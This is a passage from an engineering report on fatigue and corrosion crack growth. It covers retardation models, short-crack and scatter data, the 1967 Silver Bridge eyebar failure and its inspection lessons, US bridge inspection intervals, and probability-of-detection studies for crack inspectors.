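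Each doubling in length takes about 30% fewer flights than the last. The earlier example of a crack that doubled every 2,000 flights corresponds to an exponent of 2. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* notes that growth is approximately exponential in that case.

The growth life is very sensitive to the everyday stress. If the stress range is 10% higher and the required load is unchanged, the crack grows 1.1³, or 1.33, times as fast and the life falls by a quarter, to about 51,800 flights. With an exponent of 5, as in Withey's formula for the Comet, the same increase would shorten the life by 38%. Raising the required load by 10% instead would reduce the critical size to 10.5 mm but shorten the life by only about 3,200 flights. Doubling the toughness would quadruple the critical size but add only about 16,000 flights, whereas halving the starting crack size would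 add about 42,000.

A crack would probably grow faster in a real part than in this example. A crack beside a fastener hole has a *Y* well above 1 at first, because the hole concentrates the stress. Towards the end, ordinary flights bring *K* to at least two thirds of the toughness, where growth is usually faster than the Paris law predicts.

### Varying loads and overloads

The loads on an aircraft vary from flight to flight. The simplest correction replaces them with one equivalent stress range, found by averaging Δσ<sup>*m*</sup>. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics* (2026) does this for a test specimen that alternated between two load levels. If one flight in ten in the worked example had a stress range of 200 MPa, the average of the cubes would be 1.7 times the original value, giving an equivalent range of about 119 MPa. The 200 MPa flights would cause nearly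 half the crack growth, even though they make up only a tenth of all flights.

This average does not account for the order of the loads, which can matter a great deal. A single large load often slows the crack for thousands of cycles afterwards, an effect called retardation. The overload stretches the metal in a zone ahead of the crack tip and leaves it in compression, as an overload also did to metal at the window corners of de Havilland's Comet test section.

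An advancing crack also leaves stretched metal on its faces, which makes them touch before the load has fallen to its minimum. The crack is therefore open for only part of each cycle. Wolf Elber demonstrated this effect, called crack closure, in the late 1960s. By a standard formula that Amsterdam and colleagues use, only 55% of Δ*K* is effective when the load falls to zero in every cycle, compared with about 75% when it falls to half its maximum. With an exponent of 3, a crack would grow about two and a half times as fast in the second case for the same Δ*K*.

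Engineers commonly calculate retardation with the Wheeler model or the Willenborg model. The Wheeler model multiplies the normal growth rate by a factor between 0 and 1 until the crack has grown through the stretched zone. If an overload leaves a zone of 2 mm and an ordinary load makes one of 0.5 mm, the basic factor is 0.5/2, so growth drops to a quarter of its normal rate. After the crack has advanced 1 mm, the factor is 0.5/1, and after 1.5 mm growth is back to normal. Raising the factor to an adjustable exponent makes the slowing stronger or weaker. The Willenborg model subtracts an amount from *K* to represent the compression. Its adjustable number is the shut-off ratio, the smallest ratio of overload to ordinary load that stops the crack.

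*Fatigue Life Prediction in SAE-AMS 7475-T7351 Alloy* checks these models against earlier laboratory tests on 3 mm aluminium plates. Under FALSTAFF, a standard sequence of fighter loads, one plate lasted 4,088 flights. The NASGRO program predicted 1,425 when it ignored retardation. Such predictions err on the safe side because the crack grows more slowly than expected, although the paper calls them non-conservative, the engineering term for unsafe. They lead to unnecessary inspections and early retirement.

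Including retardation brought the predictions much closer to the test results. Under TWIST, a standard load sequence for airliner wings, two versions of the Willenborg model came within 4% and 6% of the 2,936 flights measured in the test. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers had adjusted the models to match that same test. The best shut-off ratio was 3.9 for the airliner loads and 2.7 for the fighter loads, in the same alloy. Using the fighter's value for an airliner would overestimate retardation and predict an unsafely long life.

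When the laboratory left the smallest cycles out of the airliner sequence, the plates lasted more than three times as long. According to the paper, this was because many of those cycles pushed the metal into compression and removed the benefit of earlier overloads. Leaving the smallest cycles out of the fighter sequence hardly changed the life. Predicted life also depended on the software. With the same shut-off ratio, the three programs predicted 7,976, 7,360 and 5,224 flights for the shortened airliner sequence. According to the paper, the predictions differed mainly because the programs calculate the growth threshold differently.

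Models based on crack closure are meant to calculate the slowing from the stretched metal itself. Newman, in *Prediction of Crack Growth under Variable-Amplitude Loading in Thin-Sheet 2024-T3 Aluminum Alloys*, reports predicted lives within 20% of test results for realistic sequences of loads, but only within a factor of two for isolated overloads and underloads, even though an isolated overload might be expected to be the easier case. Participants in Kevin Walker's workshop exercise, *Spike Overload Crack Growth Challenge* (2021), had similar trouble with isolated overloads. They wondered whether current models do reasonably well on realistic sequences only because the varying loads somehow relax the stretched zone. If so, a model's agreement with tests under one sequence of loads is not a good reason to trust it under another.

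The US Air Force's AFGROW handbook describes fitting a retardation model to a particular material and set of loads as one of the harder tasks in damage-tolerant design. The programme of AFGROW's 2025 user workshop includes work on a related problem, how to calculate the benefit of fasteners that fit tightly enough to compress the metal around their holes. Engineers know that these fasteners extend fatigue life, but there are too few published tests to validate the methods the Air Force might use.

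Crack growth predictions can also be wrong for a complete structure. Field, Main and Jones examined cracks from a full-scale fatigue test of the Swiss F/A-18's centre fuselage, where bulkheads carry the wing loads. They found that predicted and measured growth rates could differ significantly. The measured rates provided the evidence the Swiss Air Force needed to extend the bulkheads' life.

### Very short cracks

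A crack a few hundredths of a millimetre long may span only a few of the metal's crystal grains. It can stall at a grain boundary and then speed up again. It also has little stretched metal behind it, so it closes less than a long crack and more of each load cycle drives it forward. An engineer who relies on a threshold measured on long cracks may therefore judge a short crack harmless when it is growing.

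To measure how fast short cracks grow, Amsterdam and colleagues used a laser to make about a thousand pits, each roughly 0.08 mm deep, in each specimen. They alternated two patterns of loading, which left bands on the fracture surface, and measured the growth in each band under an electron microscope. The short cracks grew faster than long ones at the same Δ*K*. In separate tests on long cracks, growth also sped up when the maximum stress came close to the yield strength, even with Δ*K* unchanged. Both results limit the principle that cracks with equal *K* behave alike. They matter most in laboratory fatigue tests, which tend to combine small cracks with high stresses.

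Engineers predict the growth of short cracks by using a separate growth curve or the part of Δ*K* that remains after allowing for crack closure. *Notch Root Small Crack Growth Under Spectrum Loading* (2025) measured growth at individual load levels within an airliner sequence and compared it with calculated growth. This is a stricter test than comparing total lives, where errors at different loads can cancel out. *Investigation of the Damage Mechanisms Influencing the Short Crack Behavior* (2025) attributes the wide range of growth in a nickel alloy under varying loads to several kinds of damage acting together, so a single correction may not work for every metal.

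Starting the calculation at the Air Force's assumed flaw size of 1.27 mm avoids most of this difficulty. When engineers instead work back to an equivalent initial flaw of 0.05 or 0.1 mm, much of the calculated life lies in the range where the Paris law is least reliable.

### Scatter between identical specimens

Cracks of the same starting length grow at different rates even under identical loads. *The Statistical Nature of Fatigue Crack Propagation* (Virkler, Hillberry and Goel, 1978) reports the best-known measurements, made at Purdue University on 68 plates of 2024-T3 aluminium from one lot. The researchers kept the air dry, ran the plates in random order and held the loads to within a fraction of a percent. Each crack started with a half-length of 9 mm, and they recorded the cycle count at 164 fixed half-lengths up to 49.8 mm.

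According to the fitted distribution, the cracks in about 95% of the plates reached a half-length of 31 mm between 196,000 and 253,000 cycles. The upper limit is only about 30% above the lower one. The lives of the three Comet cabins varied far more, so most of that variation must have come from something other than long-crack growth, such as different starting defects, short-crack growth and differences in load.

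The Purdue plates also provide a rough check on the worked example. Its illustrative constants would predict that a crack grows from 9 to 36.2 mm in about 150,000 cycles, but the average plate took about 235,000. The constants give the right order of magnitude for this alloy but overestimate how fast the crack grows.

In almost every test the crack suddenly sped up or slowed down, sometimes changing again within a millimetre or two, as if it had reached a patch of weaker or tougher metal. In some plates the crack also grew slowly or quickly from beginning to end. Virkler and colleagues used the measured spread of growth rates to simulate 68 new tests. The simulated average was accurate, but the standard deviation of the number of cycles needed to reach 36.2 mm was 3,641, compared with 10,191 in the real tests. This is probably because fast and slow steps averaged out in the simulation, while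 growth in a real plate with slow-cracking metal stayed slow.

AFGROW's *Use of Data and Data Scatter* warns that the predicted scatter is much too wide if an engineer takes the highest growth rates from many tests and assumes that one crack grows at those rates throughout. The useful measure is how much the average curve differs between specimens. For a cautious estimate, the handbook recommends the upper limit of that variation from at least four specimens.

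Newer methods let *C* and *m* vary between specimens. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics* does this with eight specimens from a NASA dataset, using some to estimate how the constants vary and then predicting the remaining life of the others. *Predicting Crack Growth and Fatigue Life with Surrogate Models* (2020) takes a similar approach with the Purdue data, training on 47 plates and predicting the lives of the other 21.

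All the Purdue plates came from the same lot, however, while the metal in an airline's fleet comes from more than one. Growth rates can differ significantly between batches, and four specimens cut from one sheet would not reveal that difference. For this reason, *Variability of fatigue crack growth properties for 2024-T3 aluminium alloy*, a report from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, compares tests of the same alloy from 1958, 1959 and 1966.

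## Cracks driven by corrosion: the Silver Bridge

A parked aircraft or an empty bridge still corrodes, and in some metals a crack can grow under constant load. The laws in the previous section miss this growth because they give crack growth per load cycle. When corrosion is involved, growth also depends on time and on what the metal was exposed to. In 1967 a crack of this kind, about an eighth of an inch (3 mm) deep, caused the collapse of the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, which killed 46 people.

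### How corrosion changes the calculation

Corrosion often creates the defect from which a crack grows. Where a coating fails or water collects, corrosion can concentrate on one spot and form a pit, and a crack may eventually start at the bottom. Engineers can't easily predict when this will happen, because it depends on when the coating failed and how long the surface stayed wet.

The US Air Force assumes that new aircraft already contain small cracks, and it expected this assumption to also cover cracks that start at corrosion pits. According to Tiffany and colleagues, it seemed inconceivable that a crack from a pit could become critical sooner than a 0.05-inch crack present from the first day. They add that engineers should re-examine this expectation wherever the first inspection date relies on cold-worked holes or tight-fitting fasteners. Both slow the growth of the assumed crack and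 so postpone the inspection, which gives corrosion more time to start a crack.

Stress corrosion cracking is crack growth under steady tension in a corrosive environment, without repeated loading. It has a threshold, *K*<sub>ISCC</sub>, which is the stress intensity factor below which a steady load does not lengthen the crack. For a steady stress σ and a geometry factor of 1, stress corrosion begins when the crack length reaches

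*a* = (*K*<sub>ISCC</sub>/σ)²/π.

The part in the previous section's worked example had a starting crack of 1.27 mm and a critical size of 12.7 mm. Suppose it also carries a steady stress of 100 MPa. If *K*<sub>ISCC</sub> is 25 MPa√m, stress corrosion would begin at a crack size of 19.9 mm, so the part would break first. If *K*<sub>ISCC</sub> is 5 MPa√m, stress corrosion would begin at 0.8 mm, so the starting crack would grow from the first day even if the load never varied. High-strength carbon steels can resemble the second case. Tiffany and colleagues report that these steels can have very low thresholds and that stress corrosion can occur in them even in fairly mild surroundings.

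Corrosion fatigue is crack growth under repeated loads in a corrosive environment, where each cycle usually lengthens the crack more than it would in dry air. Slow cycles tend to do more harm than fast ones because the environment has longer to act on the open crack. This makes it hard to apply results from fast laboratory tests to a bridge loaded slowly by traffic. At 13.5 cycles per second, the rate in the Dutch tests of 7075 aluminium, a million cycles take about 21 hours. The Silver Bridge carried 3,500 to 4,000 vehicles a day, a fifth of them trucks, according to the West Virginia Department of Transportation's *Silver Bridge*, so a million trucks would take between three and four years to cross.

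A simple way to combine the two processes is to add them:

growth per cycle = fatigue growth per cycle + (stress corrosion growth per hour × hours per cycle).

Suppose fatigue lengthens a crack by 0.025 micrometres per flight and stress corrosion adds 0.1 mm a year. In an aircraft that makes 2,000 flights a year, the crack grows 0.15 mm a year, or 0.075 micrometres per flight. In one that makes 500 flights a year, it grows about 0.11 mm a year, or 0.225 micrometres per flight. An inspection interval counted in flights that suits the first aircraft could therefore be three times too long for the second.

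The corrosion term is also much harder to estimate than the fatigue term. Engineers can record flights or count trucks, but they rarely know the chemistry at the tip of a hidden crack or how much stress manufacturing left in the metal. Small errors matter near the threshold, where a slightly higher stress can make a dormant crack grow.

### A chain with two bars in each link

The Silver Bridge opened on 30 May 1928 between Point Pleasant, West Virginia, and Kanauga, Ohio. Its designer, J. E. Greiner, had planned a conventional suspension bridge with wire cables but let bidders offer a chain of steel bars instead. The chain was cheaper. Griggs (2022), in *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)*, describes how the American Bridge Company persuaded Greiner and the owners that it was also safe.

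Each link consisted of two parallel bars, 2 inches thick, 12 inches wide and up to 55 feet long, with an eye at each end. Pins 11 inches in diameter passed through the eyes to join the links. Two bars were enough because American Bridge used a new high-strength, heat-treated steel. In the same years the company built three chain bridges in Pittsburgh whose links alternated between eight and nine bars.

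Using only two bars per link left almost no reserve strength. Griggs gives the steel's breaking strength as 105,000 pounds per square inch, its elastic limit as 75,000 and its maximum working stress as 50,000. If one bar of a fully loaded pair broke, the stress in the other would double to 100,000, well past the elastic limit and close to the breaking strength. In a link of nine bars, the stress in the remaining eight would rise only to about 56,000.

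Engineers had once preferred chains to wire cables because chains were easy to inspect. In 1903 a panel comparing the two for New York's Manhattan Bridge counted the accessibility of all the chain's parts as a decided advantage. On the Silver Bridge an inspector could see the outside of every bar, but the pin through each eye hid the eye's inner surface, where the stress was highest.

### The collapse

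At about 5 p.m. on 15 December 1967, Christmas shoppers and heavy trucks filled the bridge, and the temperature was near freezing. The failure began in eyebar 330, in the north chain, at the first joint on the Ohio side of the Ohio tower. The NTSB's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, and The Open University's *The Failure of Eyebar 330* describe the sequence:

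1. A brittle crack ran almost instantly through the lower side of the eye.
2. The upper side could not carry the extra load, and it stretched and tore apart.
3. The other bar of the pair now pulled on only one end of the pin. The pin twisted, and the bar slipped off it.
4. With the north chain cut, the Ohio tower lost its balance and toppled. The roadway and the other tower followed.

The towers rested on rocker seats and relied on the chains to hold them upright, so the loss of one chain made total collapse certain. The NTSB says the collapse took about a minute, while the West Virginia Department of Transportation says it took less than 20 seconds. Thirty-one of the 37 vehicles on the bridge fell, 24 of them into the river. Forty-six people died and nine were injured.

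The second bar came off the pin without breaking. A stronger second bar might have made no difference, because the joint could not hold one bar in place without the other.

### Tracing the fracture

Investigators borrowed a method from air accident inquiries and laid out the wreckage in a 25-acre field beside the river. *Reassembly of Point Pleasant Bridge* (Wiles and Nishanian, 1970) compares the work to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Salvage crews had cut up some of the steel to recover bodies and clear the channel, and divers had to identify pieces by touch in the dark water. The crews eventually found the broken-off part of eyebar 330's eye. They dredged three times for the pin from that joint but never found it.

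The NTSB traced the collapse to eyebar 330 partly by elimination. It concluded from the directions in which the towers fell that the first failure was in the north chain or its supports, at or west of the Ohio tower. The tower's north leg had not failed. The supports had broken, but under larger loads than the traffic could have produced, so they must have broken after the collapse began. The first failure was therefore in the chain itself.

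Laboratory examination showed that the eye had cracked before the collapse, probably starting from a small corrosion pit. Bennett and Mindlin (1973), in *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge*, put the crack's depth at an eighth of an inch, in a part of the eye with a cross-section of 16 square inches. They attribute the fracture from so small a crack to high local stress and the steel's low toughness. The NTSB agreed that the crack was large enough to cause the fracture at the calculated stress, without a jolt from traffic.

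A rough calculation gives an idea of the toughness involved. If the metal beside the hole was at its elastic limit, about 517 MPa, the stress intensity at a crack 3.2 mm deep was

*K* = 517 × √(π × 0.0032) ≈ 52 MPa√m,

again with a geometry factor of 1. On these assumptions the steel's toughness that evening can't have been much above 52 MPa√m.

The cold mattered because this type of steel becomes more brittle as the temperature falls. The critical crack size varies with the square of the toughness. If cold weather reduced the toughness by 20%, for example, a critical depth of 5 mm on a warm day would fall to 3.2 mm. A crack between those depths could then become critical overnight without growing. This complicates any inspection schedule based on a single critical size.

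Other conditions at the joint helped the crack form. According to The Open University, manufacturing had left particularly high stress in eyebar 330, and water could pool at the bottom of the hole. The metal was therefore under tension and often wet, where nobody could clean or paint it.

The NTSB concluded that stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue acted together, but it could not determine which contributed more. Bennett and Mindlin describe the flaw as a stress corrosion crack. The difference would matter a great deal for predicting the next failure. If steady loading did most of the damage, the age of the bridge would be the better guide and banning heavy trucks would hardly slow the crack, whereas truck traffic would matter more if corrosion fatigue did most of it. Growth averaged about 0.08 mm a year over nearly 40 years, but this is a poor guide to the rate in any particular year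 because the pit had to form before the crack could start.

### Why no inspection interval would have worked

The NTSB's most important finding for damage tolerance was that no inspection method of the day could have detected the crack without taking the joint apart. The crack was on a hidden surface, and it broke the bar while it was still too small to find.

Inspection normally relies on finding a crack after it becomes detectable but before it reaches critical size. The crack in eyebar 330 reached critical size before it was detectable, so even daily inspections would not have prevented the failure.

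Griggs lists major inspections of the Silver Bridge in 1955, 1961 and 1965, all of them visual. The West Virginia Department of Transportation instead lists inspections in 1959, 1963, 1964 and 1965, and two in the summer of 1967. After the 1965 inspection, the state spent about $30,000 on the recommended repairs. The area maintenance engineer last visited the bridge on 6 December 1967, nine days before it fell.

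The joints could not realistically be taken apart, because the chain held up the bridge and also formed the top edge of the trusses that stiffened the roadway. A 1929 article in *Engineering News-Record* noted that nobody could adjust the chains after erection. Even if inspectors had found a crack, engineers would have had no obvious way to replace the bar. Griggs thinks finding a crack would probably not have saved the bridge but could have saved the people on it, since the state could have closed it.

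The other methods in this report would not have helped much either. A proof test on a cold day, with the road closed, might have revealed the crack, but only by causing the bridge to collapse. Safe-life design would have required a reliable estimate of how long the eyebars would last. Nobody could have made that estimate in 1927, because nobody knew then that stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue could affect this class of steel in ordinary rural air.

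The designers could have chosen a tougher steel, which would have raised the critical crack size, perhaps enough for inspectors to find a crack in time. They could also have used more bars in each link. The NTSB noted that with three or more bars, the failure of one would not necessarily have led to disaster.

The Silver Bridge had a twin upstream at St. Marys, West Virginia, built from the same shop drawings. The authorities closed it after the collapse and later demolished it because engineers could not assure the public that it was safe. This was a sound decision. If a structure has no second load path and a crack-prone part that nobody can inspect, the owner can replace the part, add a second path or take the structure out of use.

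A court rejected claims against West Virginia, finding that the state could not have foreseen the collapse even with reasonable care. American Bridge and Greiner agreed in 1973 to pay $950,000 to settle the lawsuits against them.

### The two-year inspection rule

The main result of the disaster was a national inspection programme. Congress required national standards in 1968, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) adopted them on 27 April 1971. According to Griggs, the standards called for inspections every two years on public bridges with spans of more than 20 feet, and more frequent inspections on bridges at higher risk.

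At first the standards covered only the federal-aid highway system. The NTSB had urged the government to look for ways to cover every highway bridge, because about 165,000 were on the federal system and 398,000 were not. Congress extended the standards to all public roads in 1978.

The two-year interval was a common limit for bridges of every age, material and design, not the result of a crack-growth calculation. It would not have saved the Silver Bridge, which by West Virginia's dates had been inspected about that often since 1963. The programme is valuable for finding damage that is easier to see. Griggs credits it with identifying many bridges that were failing or likely to fail, although a later section shows that inspectors also miss many cracks.

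In 1987 Congress addressed the weakness of the two-bar chain more directly by requiring special inspection procedures for fracture critical members, the steel parts in tension whose failure would probably bring down all or part of a bridge. Regulators now call them nonredundant steel tension members. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines such a member partly by its lack of load path redundancy, which means no other main members would hold up the bridge if it fractured. *Nonredundant Steel Tension Member Inspections*, part of the Texas transportation department's guidance, singles out eyebars among truss tension members.

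Inspectors must examine these members up close, which the regulations call a hands-on inspection. The Texas guidance also allows dye, magnetic and ultrasonic methods. Close visual inspection alone still could not find a crack like the one in eyebar 330 without taking the joint apart, but ultrasound might, because sound travels through the metal and can reach some hidden surfaces.

### Longer intervals since 2022

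Even before the latest revision, states could apply for routine inspection intervals of up to 48 months. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that more than 39,000 of the 616,096 bridges in the national inventory had intervals longer than 24 months.

The FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022) made longer intervals easier to use. Under its simpler method, called Method 1, states no longer need prior federal approval for each extended-interval policy, although they must write one and notify the FHWA. The maximum intervals under this method are:

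| Inspection | Damaged bridges or members (months) | Usual limit (months) | Lowest-risk bridges or members (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Nonredundant steel tension members | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Underwater | 24 | 60 | 72 |

Method 2 requires a panel of at least four people, including two professional engineers, to score how likely each bridge is to deteriorate and how serious the consequences would be. Routine inspection intervals can then reach 72 months, with a simpler check halfway through, but nonredundant steel members still have a 48-month limit. The FHWA must approve the panel's policy.

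A nonredundant member qualifies for a 48-month inspection interval under Method 1 only if the bridge was built after 1978 under a fracture control plan, which sets stricter requirements for materials and fabrication. The Silver Bridge's age alone would have disqualified it. The member must also be in satisfactory condition, with no history of fatigue cracks, no details that have a limited fatigue life, and no pin-and-hanger assemblies.

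Two commenters on the proposal wanted no interval above 24 months for bridges with nonredundant members, while two others asked for 72 or 96 months and cited research from Purdue University. The FHWA answered that losing such a member has serious consequences, but that the risk can still be acceptable if the loss is very unlikely. It estimated that longer intervals overall would save between $131 million and $322 million over ten years.

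The FHWA's argument is reasonable for tough steel with well-understood fatigue behaviour. It is weaker where engineers may have overlooked a way for the metal to crack, as they did in 1927. The rule assumes that bridges typically deteriorate in "a controlled and stable manner", which is a better description of rust and wear than of the cracking in eyebar 330. Under Method 2, each panel must consider section loss, fatigue and fracture in steel members. The method does not list stress corrosion cracking separately, though panels must also allow for other conditions likely to affect safety.

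The national intervals have not changed since 2022. As of July 2026, the last amendment listed in the eCFR's *Inspection procedures* was a technical correction in September 2022. *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (2026), the FHWA's April guidance for reviewing state programmes, still applies the 2022 rule.

At least one state, Nebraska, has temporarily shortened its inspection intervals. The Nebraska Department of Transportation's *Notification of Extended Bridge Inspection Interval Suspension* (2026) describes a plan to move bridges from 48-month intervals back to 24 months at the end of March. Each bridge can return to the longer interval after an inspection in the new federal format and a check of its data. Nebraska acted because of its records and did not report any new damage. The precaution makes sense because a bridge qualifies for the 48-month interval based on its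 recorded condition, so an error in the record could leave it uninspected for too long.

### Why aviation removes corrosion instead of predicting it

Aircraft engineers calculate how fatigue cracks grow, but they rarely try to predict how far corrosion will spread. Since the early 1990s, US regulators have required corrosion prevention and control programmes for many airliners. Mechanics open up listed areas on a calendar schedule, remove any corrosion and restore the protective coating. Light, local corrosion that they can grind away within the manufacturer's limits is acceptable. If they find worse, the airline may have to improve the protection or inspect more often, so engineers adjust the interval using earlier findings rather than a predicted corrosion rate.

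This works because mechanics can usually see corrosion long before it endangers the aircraft. According to Tiffany and colleagues, mechanics find and repair most pitting before it affects safety. Corrosion in concrete structures is harder to see because the steel is buried inside them, as a later section on the Surfside collapse explains.

Stress corrosion in aluminium also tends to give more warning than it did in the eyebar. Rolling and forging flatten the metal's grains, and many older high-strength alloys have little resistance to tension across the thickness. Stress corrosion cracks therefore usually spread parallel to the main loads. They can become very large without cutting through the metal that carries those loads, so inspectors generally find them before the part fails. In the other grain directions, *K*<sub>ISCC</sub> is usually so high that stress corrosion begins only when a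 crack is already near its critical size, so it hardly affects the total life.

The high-strength steels in landing gear and helicopter fittings are closer to the steel of the Silver Bridge. Manufacturers coat these parts and bombard them with small shot, which leaves the surface in compression. Tiffany and colleagues say that many parts have failed anyway. Landing gear has generally broken while aircraft were taxiing or turning, and most aeroplane parts that failed in flight had a backup. Stress corrosion has destroyed a few helicopters. Since the 1970s, the Air Force has chosen materials with a high *K*<sub>ISCC</sub> and measured fatigue crack growth in the environment where the aircraft will operate.

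Corrosion has still caused airliner accidents where maintenance or design left no safety margin. In October 1971 it broke the rear pressure bulkhead of a British European Airways Vickers Vanguard, a part that was not fail-safe. The Boeing 737 lost in 1981 had a fail-safe fuselage, but corrosion had damaged the frames and skin so severely that the remaining structure could not carry even its normal operating stress. Tiffany and colleagues attribute that accident to what appears to have been gross negligence.

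## How reliably inspectors find cracks

No inspection method available in 1967 could have found the Silver Bridge crack without taking the joint apart. Most cracks are easier to reach, but inspectors still miss some of them. Before engineers can rely on an inspection schedule, they need to know how often inspectors miss cracks of each size. They measure this by testing inspectors on cracks of known size and position.

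### The probability-of-detection curve

Probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a crack, given as a function of crack size. To measure it, researchers prepare specimens with cracks of many sizes and mix in others with no cracks. Inspectors examine every specimen without knowing which are cracked, and the researchers record a hit or a miss for each crack. Inspectors usually miss the smallest cracks and find the largest. The most informative cracks are the ones in between, which inspectors find only some of the time.

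The researchers then fit a curve to the hits and misses, usually by methods from a US military handbook, the Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). A common choice is logistic regression:

ln(POD/(1 − POD)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> ln *a*

Here *a* is the crack length, and the constants *b*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub> set the position and steepness of the curve. Suppose inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks. With *a* in millimetres, *b*<sub>0</sub> is then 0 and *b*<sub>1</sub> is about 3.2, so the formula predicts that they will find 97% of 3 mm cracks. Engineers call the 1 mm and 2 mm sizes in this example *a*<sub>50</sub> and *a*<sub>90</sub>.

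Any such curve is only an estimate, because the inspectors might have been lucky. Engineers therefore often quote a larger size, *a*<sub>90/95</sub>, at which they have 95% confidence that the POD is at least 90%. The simplest way to demonstrate it is to give an inspector 29 cracks of the same size and require all 29 to be found. If the inspector's true POD were only 90%, the chance of a perfect score would be

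0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047,

or just under 5%. With 28 cracks it would be slightly over 5%, which is why the test uses 29. The test is hard on good inspectors too. One who finds 98% of such cracks would still fail it 44% of the time.

The 95% is the level of confidence in the test result, not the share of inspectors who are this good. To cover differences between inspectors as well, NASA set standard flaw sizes that 95% of them should be able to find with 90/95 reliability. Its engineers assume that a flaw of this size remains in the worst place on a part after inspection. Damage-tolerant design depends on the size of the largest crack an inspector might miss, which can be far larger than the smallest crack anyone has found.

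NASA's standard sizes were less reliable than their definition suggests. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2023), in *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology*, traced many of them to a 1973 study of 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium. Laboratories had etched the specimens with chemicals, which made many cracks easier to see, and the analysis pooled cracks of very different sizes. Reanalysis with modern methods showed that most of the standard sizes were too small. NASA used them for five decades without apparent harm, but this is weak evidence that inspectors could find flaws that small, because most parts probably never contained one in the worst place.

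### False alarms

An inspector who reports a crack everywhere has a POD of 100%, so a POD figure means little without the rate of false alarms. Researchers can measure that rate only if they include specimens without cracks, which the 1973 study did not do.

When inspectors use an instrument, the trade-off depends on the threshold, which is how strong a signal must be before they treat it as a crack. Scratches, rough surfaces and changes in the metal also produce signals. Suppose 10 of 1,000 fastener holes are cracked. At a high threshold, an inspector might find 8 of the cracks and wrongly report 1% of the sound holes, which is about 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, the inspector might find 9 cracks but wrongly report 10% of the sound holes, which is 99 false alarms. Finding one more crack would add about 89 false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. The military handbook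 includes curves for choosing the threshold, according to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*.

### What eddy currents and ultrasound can find

Eddy-current inspection uses a coil carrying alternating current to induce currents in the metal beneath it, and a crack disturbs those currents. The method works only at or near the surface, but it can find very small cracks there. In the 1973 study, one eddy-current inspector achieved a 90/95 crack depth of 0.017 inches (0.43 mm). This is probably optimistic, because the figure was calculated from a group of cracks that included ones ten times as deep.

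Ultrasonic inspection can find cracks deep inside the metal. The inspector sends in pulses of sound and looks for reflections, but a crack at the wrong angle may reflect the sound away from the instrument. The FHWA's *Nondestructive Evaluation of T1 Steel in the Sherman Minton Bridge* (2024) describes how well this worked on a bridge over the Ohio River that Indiana closed in 2011 because of cracked welds. Inspectors had to pass a practical test before working on the bridge. To pass the ultrasonic test, they had to find every flaw in the test plates, and six of the seven who took it did. The shortest flaw was 0.4 inches (10 mm) long. The published results cover only four flaws, too few to establish a 90/95 size.

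The same methods did worse on the bridge itself. Engineers cut cores from the welds and compared them with the inspection reports. Excluding places where other steel may have blocked access, ultrasound had found six of 13 confirmed flaws and radiography, which uses X-rays or gamma rays, had found seven. Both methods had missed the same three. The true detection rates may be lower, because engineers took many of the cores where an inspection had reported something. Five other cores contained no flaw, although one of the methods had reported a flaw at each location. At one of these locations, two ultrasonic inspectors from different firms had independently reported a flaw.

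Ultrasonic inspection is difficult partly because inspectors judge a flaw by the strength of its reflection. In the practical tests, their readings for the same flaw differed by as much as 16 decibels. Under the welding code, only about 5 decibels separate a flaw that is always rejected from one that is accepted in plates about as thick as the bridge's.

### Thirty inspectors at Purdue

Most bridge inspection is visual. It needs little equipment, but the crack must reach a surface the inspector can see, and paint, rust, dirt or poor light can hide it. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) reports Purdue University's measurements of how well visual inspection works.

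The researchers built a frame resembling a two-span highway bridge and hung short pieces of girder from it, about 25 feet above the ground. Inspectors worked from a lift, in safety harnesses, with a wooden deck shading the steel. The researchers had grown most of the cracks by repeated loading in a laboratory, but had machined those at rivet holes. All 30 inspectors were working professionals, received the same instructions and examined the specimens in the same order.

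| Inspection | Inspectors | Average share of cracks found |
|---|---|---|
| From the ground | 11 | 4% |
| Hands-on, weathering steel | 11 | 11% |
| Hands-on, painted steel | 30 | 65% |

The first two figures make the inspectors look less reliable than they were. Some cracks could not be seen from the ground, and rust gradually covered the cracks in the weathering steel, which is meant to form a protective layer of rust. On a real bridge, traffic would keep opening such cracks. The researchers dropped both inspections partway through the study.

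The main results come from 147 painted steel specimens, which contained 70 cracks between ½ inch and 5⅜ inches long. Inspectors took just over four hours on average. The *a*<sub>50</sub> was 1 inch (25 mm) and the *a*<sub>90</sub> was 5½ inches (140 mm), slightly longer than any crack in the test. The results varied too much to calculate an *a*<sub>90/95</sub>. Excluding three inspectors who did no better on long cracks than on short ones reduced the *a*<sub>90</sub> to 4½ inches, but a bridge owner would have to identify such inspectors before excluding them.

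This curve is very flat. In the earlier example, inspectors missed only 3% of cracks three times as long as the *a*<sub>50</sub>. By the same formula, the Purdue inspectors would miss about a fifth of them. Engineers calculated that a 2½-inch crack could break a main tension member of the Sherman Minton Bridge in freezing weather, so a crack can be dangerous well before visual inspection finds it reliably.

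The best inspector found 60 of the 70 cracks and the worst found 22. False alarms ranged from 14 to 268 per inspector, with an average of 90. Inspectors with more false alarms did not find more cracks, as they would have if the inspectors had differed only in how readily they reported one. Some inspectors were therefore better than others at telling a crack from a scratch or a flaw in the paint.

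Crack length affected detection most, with each additional inch raising the chance of detection by about 16 percentage points. Inspectors were about 16 points less likely to find cracks at welds and in girder webs than those at rivet holes. Every inspector missed one 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld, while 23 of the 30 found a ½-inch cut at a rivet hole. Since the rivet-hole cracks were the machine-cut ones, the results may overstate how well inspectors find real fatigue cracks.

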